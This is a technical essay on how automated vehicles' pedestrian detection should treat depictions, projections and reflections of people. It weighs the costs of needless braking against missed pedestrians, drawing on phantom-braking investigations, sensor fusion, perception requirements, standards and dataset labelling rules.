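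Repetition also makes each needless brake more harmful, because a driver who loses patience may switch the function off. Suppose the function has a 1% chance of preventing a pedestrian collision over the rest of the car's life, and one driver in five switches it off for good after a needless emergency stop. Each such stop then adds harm equivalent to 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 misses. If the harm was previously equivalent to 0.001 misses, the total triples and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the risk of drivers switching the function off cannot justify a very high threshold unless they do it readily. The effect is smaller if the car turns the function back on at the next start.

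The driver's attention changes the result much more. If an attentive driver would stop in time for 99 of every 100 people the function misses, the average harm from a miss is only a hundredth of M. The ratio then falls from 1,000 to 10, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 9%.

Braun and colleagues may have called a detection rate of about 90% acceptable in driver assistance, as long as false alarms are almost absent, because the driver is also watching for people. If the function misses 10% of people and the driver independently misses 1%, together they miss only 0.1%. A driverless vehicle would have to detect 99.9% of people by itself to do as well. This calculation overstates the safety of driver assistance, though, because darkness or a parked van can hide the same person from both the driver and the camera. Drivers may also watch the road less carefully as they come to rely on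 the function.

A needless brake also does more harm without a driver, since nobody can press the accelerator to end it. But if that harm doubles while the harm from a miss rises a hundredfold, a miss is still 50 times as bad relative to a needless brake as it was with a driver. A developer who moves software from driver assistance to a driverless vehicle therefore cannot keep the same threshold.

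### What needless braking has cost

One large investigation of phantom braking found many complaints and no crashes. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, closed its inquiry into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars on 29 June. It had counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or roughly one for every 27 cars. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

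Such events need not end in a collision. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a driver who keeps two seconds behind the car ahead has a gap of 58 metres. If the car ahead slows by 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind keeps a constant speed, the gap shrinks by 6.7 metres. It continues to shrink until one of the drivers reacts, but the Tesla drivers usually pressed the accelerator, and their cars did not come to a complete stop.

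The inquiry covered Tesla's cruise control and driver-assistance packages, which NHTSA distinguishes from automatic emergency braking. The agency said that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the cars braked, because complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and related press coverage.

Two investigations of Honda cars do concern automatic emergency braking, and both include alleged crashes.

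| Cars | Function | Vehicles | Reports | Alleged crashes in those reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control and driver assistance | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Emergency braking | Over 3 million | 1,294 | 31 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Emergency braking | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |

NHTSA opened the second stage of its CR-V and Accord investigation on 15 April 2024 (NHTSA, 2024). The investigation covers over 3 million vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. Adding reports from other sources to the complaints it had received, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the alleged defect. NHTSA (2025) listed no deaths for the Insight and Passport.

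In both cases Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits. Many customers complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. A jury has since sided with Honda in a class action over the CR-V and Accord, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. The Miami Herald reports that by the time of the trial, the suit covered only the 2017–2019 CR-V and the 2018–2020 Accord.

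Honda has also announced new software for certain cars from the same model years. *Product Update* (Blank, 2026), a notice to dealers, attributes possible unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". Honda issued the change on 24 July and called it a product update, not a recall. The verdict settled a legal claim, so it does not contradict the notice. The federal investigation was still open before the trial, according to *Honda sued over phantom braking in CR-V and Accord* on the car website GearCrushers.

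None of these investigations looked separately at braking for pictures of people, and there appears to be no public count of the rear-end crashes it has caused. The Honda complaints still allow a rough upper estimate for N. About 2.4% of the CR-V and Accord complaints alleged a crash. The true share of needless brakes that end in a crash is probably much lower, because drivers are more likely to report a crash than braking that did no damage. But suppose the share is 2.4%, and that a rear-end crash is a fiftieth as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Crashes then add about 0.05% of M to the average harm of a needless brake. If that were the only harm, the threshold would be about 0.05%. Rear-end crashes are a reason to avoid needless braking, but on these assumptions they do not justify ignoring a figure with a 1% chance of being real.

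A bus is different because many of its passengers stand, without seat belts. On 26 October 2026, a bus driver in Tallinn braked sharply for a delivery robot that had entered a crossing on a red light. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), citing the city's transport company, reports that standing passengers fell and up to nine people were injured. The Machine Record's incident catalogue entry, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, reports that the bus also hit the robot, and Loštšin's *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (2026) also describes a collision.

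A human driver braked for a real object here, so the incident isn't an example of phantom braking and shows only what a hard stop can do to people inside a bus. If an emergency stop in a full bus injured one passenger on average, and that injury were a fiftieth as bad as hitting a pedestrian, the threshold for braking would be about a 2% chance that the pedestrian is real. A driverless bus therefore has more to gain than a car from recognising a poster early.

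Advertising may have contributed to the Tallinn collision in another way. The Machine Record reports that Starship, the robot's operator, blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals.

### What missed people have cost

The Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 was designed to withhold its hardest braking for one second to limit false alarms, as described earlier.

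By the cost rule, this delay applied in the wrong cases. A second of checking adds little risk when a pedestrian is far away, because the car can still stop afterwards. When stopping already requires braking at more than 7 m/s², the car has no time to spare, and a second of braking at that rate would take 25 km/h off its speed. The temptation to suppress the most urgent detections is understandable, because those detections also cause the most violent needless braking.

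Uber's design also relied on the human operator to take over during the delay. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a mobile phone. A developer who assumes an attentive driver when setting the threshold needs evidence for that assumption.

The delay was only part of the failure. The case is evidence that suppression can remove the last chance to make a collision less severe, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

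Some people may also be much more likely than average to be missed. Drury (2026), in a post linking to a report by the technology website heise on a test by the German motoring club ADAC, writes that emergency braking in many cars works worse for people in some high-visibility clothing. Drury attributes this to the cars failing to recognise people with reflective stripes. The post gives no detection rates, and it doesn't establish whether the cars failed to detect these people or detected them and then discarded the detection.

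The result still matters for suppression. Road workers and emergency crews wear such clothing because they stand in or near traffic. If a filter rejects 2% of all people, those errors could be spread evenly or fall almost entirely on a group like this one. Testing the filter only on ordinary pedestrians would not reveal which is the case.

Missed detections are also harder to count than needless brakes. A driver notices when the car brakes for a shadow and can complain. If the software discards a detection of a real person, and that person then steps back or the driver brakes, nobody may ever know about the error. A manufacturer that adjusts its software in response to complaints will therefore tend to hear only about needless braking.

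### Does the flatness test pay off?

The flatness test that Gomez-Donoso and colleagues developed rejects a figure if its measured points lie on one plane. On the team's own street images, it correctly rejected 26 of 30 depictions (86.7%) but wrongly rejected 1 of 46 real people (2.2%).

Suppose a car meets 1,000 real people and 1,000 depictions and, without the test, would brake for all of them. The test prevents about 867 needless brakes but makes the car miss about 22 real people. It is therefore worth using only if missing a real person is less than about 40 times as bad as braking needlessly (867 / 22).

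The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. Of the roughly 889 figures that the test rejects, 22 (2.4%) are real people. At that rate, braking for a rejected figure is justified if missing a person is more than about 40 times as bad as braking needlessly. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold for braking is a 0.1% chance that the figure is real, so the car should still brake for figures that the test has rejected.

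The break-even point rises with the number of depictions that the car meets for each real person. If k is that number, then

break-even ratio = k × 0.867 / 0.0217 ≈ 40 × k.

If missing a real person is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the test is worth using only if the car meets at least 25 depictions for every real person. This ratio, k, includes only figures the car would brake for without the test, so it leaves out most roadside posters and most people on the pavement. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of k. It could be high on a route where the car often stops behind buses with pictures of people on them, and close to zero in a residential street.

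The rejection rate for real people is even less certain than these figures suggest, because the test rejected only one of the 46. The break-even ratio would have halved to about 20 if it had rejected two, and the test would have seemed worthwhile at any ratio if it had rejected none. The table uses the 95% confidence interval for this rate, about 0.4% to 11.3%, and keeps the rejection rate for depictions at 86.7%.

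| Depictions per real person (k) | Break-even ratio at 11.3% of people rejected | At 2.2% | At 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 4 | 23 |
| 1 | 8 | 40 | 225 |
| 10 | 76 | 400 | 2,250 |
| 100 | 765 | 4,000 | 22,500 |

Using the larger Sydney sample, in which the test rejected 3 of 185 people, raises the central estimate only to about 53 for equal numbers of encounters, with an interval of about 19 to 157. This estimate combines people from one set of recordings with depictions from another, so it is only a rough check.

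With a tolerance of 0.02, the test rejected 22 of the 30 depictions and none of the 46 people. Gomez-Donoso and colleagues preferred 0.06, which rejected four more depictions but also one person. The higher tolerance rejects 13.3 percentage points more of the depictions and 2.2 points more of the people. If a vehicle encounters both equally often, the change is worthwhile only if missing a person is less than about six times as bad as braking needlessly. The higher tolerance gives more correct decisions in total, 71 of 76 instead of 68, but that total counts both kinds of error equally.

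### When two sensors disagree

A car with a camera and a lidar can brake only when both detect a person, or when either does. Suppose the camera detects 98% of real people and the lidar 97%, and their errors are independent. If both must detect a person, the car detects 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.1% of people. If either is enough, the car misses only the 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of people whom both sensors miss, and detects 99.94%.

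On posters the effect is reversed. The table assumes that the camera reports 90% of life-size posters as people and the lidar 5%.

| Rule | Real people found | Real people missed per 10,000 | Posters reported as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 98% | 200 | 90% |
| Both must agree | 95.1% | 494 | 4.5% |
| Either suffices | 99.94% | 6 | 90.5% |

Requiring the camera and lidar to agree removes nearly all the false detections from posters, but misses about 80 times as many people as accepting a detection from either sensor. It is better than using the camera alone only if a miss is less than about 29 times as bad as a needless brake, again assuming equal numbers of encounters. Accepting either sensor adds very few posters, because the camera already reports most of them. But it also adds the lidar's own false alarms, such as a roughly person-shaped post or bush, and with radar it would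 add ghosts.

The camera and lidar probably don't miss real people independently. Heavy rain weakens both sensors, and a parked car can hide a child from both. If the lidar misses everyone the camera misses, the car finds 97% of people when both sensors must agree and 98% when either is enough. The second rule's advantage is then one percentage point, compared with almost five if the misses were independent. A shared processing step has a similar effect. If the software looks for lidar points only inside the camera's detection boxes, the lidar can't find a person the camera missed.

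The camera and lidar can also raise the same false alarm, and requiring them to agree does little to prevent it. A window can produce the same false figure at the same place in both sensors, and a shop mannequin has a person's shape in both.

The choice of sensors may affect needless braking. In its Tesla inquiry, NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in the company's complaint and field data aligned with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This is weak evidence, because NHTSA did not isolate the effect of the radar, and Tesla presumably changed much of its software at the same time.

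Software can give the sensors different weights. With the rates above and equal numbers of posters and people, a figure that the camera detects and the lidar does not has a 3.3% chance of being a real person. A driver-assistance developer using a threshold of 9% could reasonably ignore it. In a driverless vehicle with a threshold of 0.1%, the lidar's failure to detect anyone is not enough to cancel the response. Cancelling it would take positive evidence that the figure is an image, such as dense lidar points forming a flat panel that extends past the figure's outline.

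### Slowing down before the software is sure

In most of the examples so far, the car can only brake fully or not at all. A car can also ease off while it collects more evidence, then brake fully once it confirms a person.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects a possible person 40 metres ahead, but cannot confirm that the person is real until it is 15 metres away. After a further 0.5 seconds, it brakes fully at 7 m/s². The table compares three ways of covering the 25 metres between detection and confirmation, with any gentle braking continuing during the 0.5-second delay.

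| Braking before confirmation | Speed at 15 m | Result if the person is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | The car hits the person at 32 km/h |
| 1 m/s² | 43 km/h | The car hits the person at about 6 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 35 km/h | The car stops about 5 m short |

If the figure turns out to be a poster, braking at 2 m/s² will have delayed the passengers by less than a second, including the time needed to regain speed. A following car that did not react would get about 4.5 metres closer during the gentle braking. It would get about 14 metres closer during a full stop, and still be travelling at 50 km/h when the car ahead came to rest.

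Each response has its own threshold. If slowing early costs E when nobody is there, and prevents a share s of the harm when someone is, then it is worthwhile if

p > E / (E + s × M).

Suppose a needless full brake does a thousandth of the harm of missing a real person, and needlessly slowing early does a fiftieth of the harm of a needless full brake. If slowing early prevents 80% of the harm of a miss, it is justified when the probability that a person is or will be in the car's path exceeds about 0.0025%, compared with 0.1% for full braking. A one-in-500 chance that a person at the kerb will step out is therefore plenty of reason to slow a little, much as a careful human driver does.

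With a driver on board, the vehicle can also give a warning, which does little harm if the detection is false, and an attentive driver can often identify a poster at a glance. But a driver who hears a warning at every bus stop may start to ignore them. A driverless vehicle can respond only by changing its speed.

Gentle braking becomes a problem if the car does it too often. On a street with an illuminated figure at every bus stop, a car that brakes gently for each one might never reach the speed of the traffic around it. A fleet could reduce this by storing the positions of known posters and lowering p for the printed figures. The record should apply only to the panel itself, since a real person may be standing in front of it the next time a car passes.

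The software also needs a default for figures that are still doubtful when the car reaches the last point at which it can stop. At 50 km/h, that point is about 21 metres from the figure. In driver assistance, the developer may choose to have the system warn the driver and leave the decision to them. A driverless car with a threshold of 0.1% has to brake unless it has strong evidence that the figure is a picture. If a child runs out from behind a van 12 metres ahead, the car is already too close to stop, and any time spent confirming the detection raises the speed of the impact.

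## Should the requirement demand a physical, three-dimensional body?

A perception requirement sets what a vehicle must detect, and so which detections count as errors. If it requires only that a car detect pedestrians, one engineer could build a car that reports a printed image of a man at a bus stop as a pedestrian, and another could fail the car for doing so. Both would be following the requirement, because it does not define "pedestrian".

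Demanding a physical body settles that disagreement, but it becomes dangerous if a developer takes it to mean that the car must confirm that the body is physical before reacting, because the car often cannot do so in time.

### Five ways to write the requirement

- **Appearance rule:** report whatever looks like a person.
- **Body rule:** report only a human body that is physically present.
- **Evidence rule:** report a person unless there is positive evidence of an image.
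- **Obstacle rule:** avoid any solid object, whatever its class.
- **Path rule:** report only people who could enter the vehicle's path.

The appearance rule matches what a detector already does, and a car following it never discards a real person because of a faulty depth measurement. But under this rule, braking for a poster is correct, and missing a person who does not look like one, such as someone in a bulky costume, does not count as an error. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing hazards in automated driving, lists an object's unusual appearance among the conditions that can contribute to a miss.

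If the requirement demands a physical body, a tester standing in the street can check whether a person is there, and the right answer is the same for a car with one camera as for a car with five lidars. Detecting a pedestrian in a depiction, a projected figure or the apparent position of a reflection counts as an error, so developers have a reason to reduce these detections. The requirement does not specify what a car should do when it cannot determine whether a person is there.

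Under the evidence rule, a doubtful figure counts as a person until the car has grounds to reject it. The flatness test from Gomez-Donoso and colleagues follows this rule by rejecting a figure only if it finds an upright plane. The neural network they tried instead had to recognise the shape of a person, and it rejected far more real people. This is partly because of its training data, but ruling out a flat panel is also easier than confirming a body from noisy points.

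The evidence rule fails as a definition, though. A car that never tests for flatness never has evidence that a figure is an image, so every poster it brakes for would count as a correct detection.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) makes a good case for requiring a car to detect obstacles within 10 metres rather than all pedestrians within that distance. The pedestrian requirement can never be complete, because nobody can list every condition that makes something a pedestrian. Engineers can specify the obstacle requirement precisely and meet it with conventionally programmed software and suitable sensors. The obstacle requirement is also stricter, because detecting every obstacle includes detecting every pedestrian. A car that follows it does not need to decide whether the actors pictured on a bus are real, because it must not hit the bus anyway.

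The path rule focuses on people the car might hit. Feifel and colleagues partly did this when they tested 44 detectors on 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the emergency braking distance they used. With a low enough confidence threshold, 37 of the detectors could find all 348 people. But low thresholds also produced many ghost detections, and even the best detector averaged 0.48 per image at the threshold chosen to protect these people. Many of those ghosts may have been far from the car's path, and a path rule would not count them.

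The word "could" makes the path rule difficult to apply. A car at 50 km/h takes 2.9 seconds to reach a point 40 metres ahead, and a person running at 15 km/h covers 12 metres in that time, so nearly everyone on either pavement could enter the car's path. But if a developer reads "could" as "probably will", the rule excludes a child who suddenly runs into the road.

The table shows what each rule requires when an engineer takes it literally.

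| Case | Appearance rule | Body rule | Evidence rule | Obstacle rule | Path rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors printed on the bus ahead | Report them | Do not report them | Report them until the car has measured a flat panel | Avoid the bus | Unclear whether pictures count |
| Figure projected onto the lane | Report it | Do not report it | Report it until the car has measured bare road | Nothing to avoid | Unclear whether it counts |
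| Person in front of a poster | Report both figures | Report only the real person | Report both, then drop the printed one | Avoid the person and the panel | Report the real person if they could step out |
| Person behind glass | Report | Report | Report | Avoid the building | Report only if they could come out in time |
| Reflected person at a blind corner | Report at the image's position | Report at the true position | Report at the image's position, then drop it | Nothing to avoid until the person is in view | Report at the true position |
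| Figure too distant for depth to be measured | Report | Report if real, which the car cannot yet tell | Report | Avoid if solid and in the way | Report if real and able to reach the path |

Billboards, bus-stop posters and video screens give the same results as the bus, except that the solid object is usually outside the car's path. Polished vehicles and wet roads behave like other reflective surfaces.

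When a person stands in front of a poster of a man, the evidence rule works only if the evidence is about the figure being judged. The poster's flat panel is evidence that the printed man is an image, but not that the person in front of it is, even if the detector has drawn one box around both.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* gives an example of a constraint a developer might add: a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, because a figure there may be a mannequin. This constraint would remove many false detections, but real people also stand in shop windows, and some are about to walk out of the door.

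At the blind corner, the evidence rule is correct about the image, but once the car has established that the figure is a reflection, the rule allows it to disregard the warning that a real person is nearby. Only the body rule and the path rule refer to that person's true position, and neither specifies how the car should find it.

### A definition is not a test

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* gives being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall as a simple example of a condition that every pedestrian meets. This is true of almost everyone, but a car that tests for it can still reject a real pedestrian, because the car has only an estimate of the person's height. If the software overestimates distance by 40%, a man 1.8 metres tall appears to be 2.5 metres tall and fails the test.

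The same applies to physical presence. Every pedestrian has a body that occupies space, so presence belongs in the definition. But a car can only infer presence from measurements, which may be missing or wrong. At 80 km/h, the stereo cameras in the earlier example could not measure a body's depth by the time the car had to brake, so a car that had to confirm depth first would brake too late for every pedestrian.

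Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, divide perception requirements into a concept specification and a performance specification. The concept specification lists what the vehicle has to perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose, extent and activity. The performance specification sets the detection range, the timing and the uncertainty that is acceptable in each situation. A demand for a physical body belongs in the concept specification, while the performance specification covers how sure the car must be before it reacts. That threshold can differ between gentle slowing and an emergency stop.

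*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how hard it is to write one sentence that requires a system both to brake for pedestrians and to avoid braking unnecessarily. SMIRK is a demonstration pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in simulation. Its top-level requirement is to brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". Any real system will sometimes brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should, and the requirement doesn't specify which error is worse.

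The team therefore split the sentence into two requirements. The first, from the "if", is to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from collision. The second, from the "and only if", is to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data".

The split makes sense because the hazards differ. The team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can brake. It rated needless braking as somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and said the driver could not counteract it. In a vehicle without a driver, nobody could compensate for a missed pedestrian either.

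The new requirements do not cover posters of people. A photograph of a person closely resembles training images of people, so a filter for unfamiliar input would probably let it through. The non-pedestrians in SMIRK's data were simple shapes such as cones and cylinders. The system also applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. That rule might reject a figure high on a billboard but not one at pavement level.

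A less obvious weakness of the "if" requirement is that the camera software can meet it even when the radar misses someone, because the software has to identify a person only after the radar has found an object. This is reasonable for a single component, and the miss would still count as a failure under the top-level sentence. It becomes a problem if a tester judges the whole car the same way.

Suppose a car requires both its camera and its lidar to detect a person, and it encounters 10,000 people. With the earlier detection rates of 98% for the camera and 97% for the lidar, and independent errors, it misses 494 of them. If the requirement defines a pedestrian as a person whose body the lidar has confirmed, the 300 people the lidar missed no longer count as pedestrians. The camera misses 194 of the remaining 9,700, so the official miss rate is 2.0%, although the car missed 4.9% of the people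 it encountered.

### The case for a second sensor

Supporters of confirmation by a second sensor can accept that definition and still object that it will not prevent any needless stops. A camera's error on a poster is systematic, so the protection has to come from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, not from a higher camera score. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* made this argument years ago, using the example of image-recognition software that mistook cyclists pictured on the back of a van for real ones.

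The car could also check only whether something solid stands where the camera detects a person, without measuring the body's shape. In the earlier example, about 28 lidar pulses hit an adult at 50 metres. That is enough for this check, even though stereo cameras cannot measure the body's depth at that distance. The depth limit is therefore not an objection to this version of the proposal.

But the weaker check also removes fewer pictures. Poster panels and buses are solid, so people printed on them would pass. The check would stop a car from braking for a projected figure, but the evidence rule can do that too. If the lidar measures bare road where the figure's legs should be, the car has positive evidence that nobody is standing there.

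The two approaches differ when the second sensor returns nothing useful, perhaps because of heavy rain or a dirty lens. A car that needs confirmation then does not react, while a car that needs evidence of an image does. Suppose the car meets k pictures for every real person, and the sensor fails equally often on both. The unresolved figures then contain the same mix, and by the cost rule, reacting to them is right if

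cost of a miss / cost of a needless brake > k.

In the earlier example, this ratio was about 10 with an attentive driver and 1,000 for a driverless car. Requiring confirmation before hard braking is then defensible if the car would otherwise brake for more than 10 pictures per real person in the first case, or more than 1,000 in the second. These thresholds would fall to 2 and 200 if the sensor returned nothing five times as often for pictures as for people. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often a second sensor fails to detect real people and how often it returns nothing for pictures.

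### Why avoiding solid objects is not enough

Some systems avoid the question of class by estimating which parts of the surrounding space are full. Engineers call this occupancy-based perception. The software divides the space into cells, often a few tens of centimetres across, and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. When a lidar pulse returns from a cell, that cell is probably occupied, and the cells that the pulse crossed on the way are probably empty. The software combines the measurements by multiplying odds:

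new odds = old odds × P(measurement if occupied) / P(measurement if empty).

Suppose each pulse that returns from a cell triples the odds that the cell is occupied, and each pulse that passes through halves them. After two returns, a cell that started at even odds has odds of 9 to 1, a 90% probability of being occupied. The software then treats it as an obstacle, whether it contains a pedestrian or a post.

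Other systems use a neural network to estimate occupancy from several cameras, usually after training on examples labelled with lidar. Some also estimate a speed and a class for each cell. Such a network may treat a picture of a person as having volume, as the depth networks did with murals and screens, so the obstacle rule does not necessarily prevent false detections from posters.

Coarse cells can also hide people. If one pulse hits a child's arm and three others pass beside it through the same cell, the odds become 3 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.375, a probability of 27%, and the software treats the cell as empty. Movement causes a similar error. Ten pulses passing through an empty cell reduce the odds to about 1 in 1,000. If a person then steps into it, the software needs seven returns to bring the odds above even. At one update per scan and ten scans per second, that takes 0.7 seconds, during which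 a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres. If developers stop the odds from falling below 1 to 20, three returns are enough, but stray points then produce more false obstacles.

Even with perfect occupancy data, a car would still need to distinguish people from other objects. A post 2 metres from the car's path will stay there, but a person in the same place can reach the path in about 1.4 seconds at walking pace. Software that estimates speed can track someone who is already moving, but it has no basis for predicting that a stationary object might start moving unless it identifies the object as a person. A car can also safely pass half a metre from a post, while a pedestrian needs more room and may have priority at a crossing. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* adds the case in which a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is a pedestrian.

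*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) cites the Tempe crash as an example of what can happen when a system detects a person but does not classify them consistently.

A requirement can include both rules. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests giving obstacle detection to programmed software and pedestrian detection to a machine-learned component. The car would then stop for anything solid in its path, and use the pedestrian classification to decide how much room to leave and how early to slow down. If it rejected actors pictured on the side of a bus, it would still stop for the bus if it were in its path.

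### What standards and research say

The standards considered here provide methods for finding and arguing about such problems. Their published summaries and guidance are more general than a rule for posters.

According to its abstract, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise from insufficient specification as well as from insufficient performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives an example of each in an object detector: a detection range unsuited to the vehicle's operating conditions, and a detection rate that is too low. A requirement that does not specify whether pictures count as pedestrians leaves a gap in the specification.

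ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. Its abstract includes the risk of undesired behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", a term that would fit a detector reporting a poster as a person.

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. A safety case is a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, states that UL 4600 "does not require any specific technology or design approach". A developer could therefore argue for confirmation by lidar or for a camera-only system, but the argument would need to be credible in either case.

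*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) shows how engineers can leave out the question of a physical body when they turn a requirement for the whole vehicle into one for a neural network. In its example, the requirement to identify a pedestrian becomes a requirement that the detector's box be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A box around the printed man can meet that requirement. The guidance uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what the explicit requirements state, and describes a complete set of concrete requirements as very hard to write for an open environment.

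In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners have similar trouble specifying requirements in advance. Their difficulties included edge cases and specifications for data and annotations. If nobody writes the definition down, the annotators' instructions take its place. A team that tells annotators to box everyone they see may teach its detector the appearance rule without having chosen it.

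Two other standards show that "a human body" is too narrow if taken literally. BSI's *Safety of machinery safety related sensors used for the protection of persons* notes that sensors in public places may also have to detect people's equipment, such as wheelchairs and walking sticks. ISO (2018) specifies the dummies that represent adults and children in tests of active safety functions. If only human bodies counted, braking for one of these dummies would be an error.

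### A worked draft

The draft below, written for a driverless car, uses the body rule as its definition, the evidence rule as its default, and the path rule to decide which people its limit on suppression covers. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to derive its own.

1. **Definition.** A pedestrian is a human body, in any posture, that physically occupies space outside a vehicle. The term includes a wheelchair, a walking aid and anything the person is carrying or pushing. Depictions, projected figures and the apparent positions of reflections are not pedestrians. In tests, a pedestrian target that conforms to ISO 19206-2 counts as a pedestrian. This clause determines which reports are errors. It does not require the vehicle to verify a body before responding.
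2. **Default when evidence is lacking.** The vehicle shall treat a figure that resembles a pedestrian as a pedestrian until it has positive evidence that this figure is an image. A missing or inconclusive measurement is not such evidence. Evidence that a surface is flat applies only to figures on that surface, and not to anyone in front of it. If the vehicle rejects a figure as an image, it shall still respond to any solid object in the same place.
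3. **Limit on suppressed people.** Of the pedestrians who are in the vehicle's path, or could enter it before the vehicle has passed, suppression shall remove or delay a necessary response to no more than 1 in 10,000. The limit is 1 in 5,000 within each of these groups: children, wheelchair users, people in high-visibility clothing, and people within 1 metre of a picture of a person.
4. **Limit on needless braking.** The vehicle shall brake harder than 3 m/s² for a depiction, a projected figure or a reflection no more than once per 10,000 km, and more gently no more than once per 100 km. If it cannot meet both this clause and clause 3, the developer shall restrict the operating conditions and shall not relax clause 3.
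5. **Reflections.** When the vehicle classifies a figure as a reflection, it shall discard the apparent position. Unless it has matched the reflection to a person whom it detects directly, it shall keep a possible pedestrian at the mirrored position, with a margin of 1 metre, for 3 seconds after the reflection disappears. If it cannot tell a reflection from a person behind glass, it shall keep both possibilities.
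6. **Operating conditions.** These limits apply at speeds up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, in dry weather and in moderate rain. The vehicle shall not drive itself in other conditions, and shall slow down and stop in a safe place if such conditions arise during a journey.

Clause 3 counts people rather than images because per-image rates can hide how misses are distributed. SMIRK's requirements allow a false negative rate of up to 7% within 50 metres. They also require that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the software miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. At a 7% miss rate, only about 96% of sequences would pass if the misses were independent. If the misses all fell on the same people, the software would miss the same 7% of pedestrians in every image.

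The flatness test would not meet clause 3, because it rejected 3 of the 185 people in Sydney, about 160 times the permitted share. Assuming missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, a check that met the limit and removed 87% of pictures would be worth using even if the car encountered only one picture for every eight people.

The limit in clause 4 allows a car that covers 12,000 km a year about one needless hard brake a year. A fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, each covering 200 km a day, could have 20 a day. The limit on gentle braking may be harder to meet. Clause 2 requires the car to treat a distant figure as a person, and on a street with a poster at every bus stop, slowing for each one would use up the allowance for 100 km within a few hundred metres. To comply, the developer would need evidence that is available from farther away, such as the distance between a figure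 and the surface behind it, or a stored map of known panels.

A version for driver assistance could relax clause 3 to 1 in 100 if the driver would stop in time for 99 of every 100 people the function suppressed. It could also require a second sensor to confirm a figure before the car brakes hard, as long as people whom that sensor fails to confirm count towards the same limit.

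## How can one check that a vehicle meets the requirement?

The cheapest check is to run the detector on recorded street images and compare its detections with the boxes annotators drew. The result depends partly on how the annotators treated posters and reflections, and datasets have different rules for this.

### What annotators do with a picture of a person

Braun and colleagues gave depictions and reflections of people their own class in EuroCity Persons. They count detections of either as errors because of how vehicles would use the detector, but note that the labels make it easy for anyone who prefers a more lenient policy to ignore these errors.

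*CityPersons*, a set of pedestrian labels by Zhang, Benenson and Schiele for images from cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, follows the lenient policy. Annotators searched each image for fake humans, such as people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and marked them as ignore regions. The training software takes no background examples from these regions, so the detector learns nothing from them.

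When the team left some regions of an older dataset out of training, the miss rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Those regions contained crowds and figures that annotators could not identify, so labelling them as background would often have been wrong. With a poster, however, the annotator knows that nobody is there, so leaving it out discards a correct background label.

*Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) includes the full labelling rules for the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of camera and lidar recordings. Under these rules, annotators leave mannequins, statues, billboards, posters and reflections of people unlabelled. An unlabelled poster counts as background, so a detector that reports it as a pedestrian makes an error, and a detector trained on these labels should learn to reject it.

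Waymo's annotators also leave out any object they cannot identify as a pedestrian from the camera image. Some of these objects will be real people. Under the draft requirement, a vehicle must treat doubtful figures as pedestrians, but a detector that did so would lose points on this dataset. EuroCity Persons avoids the problem by putting doubtful figures in ignore regions.

In Open Images, a large collection of general photographs, annotators draw a box around a person shown on a poster or in another image, label it as a person, and add an attribute marking it as a depiction. If a developer trains a detector on these boxes but overlooks the attribute, the detector learns to classify images of people as people.

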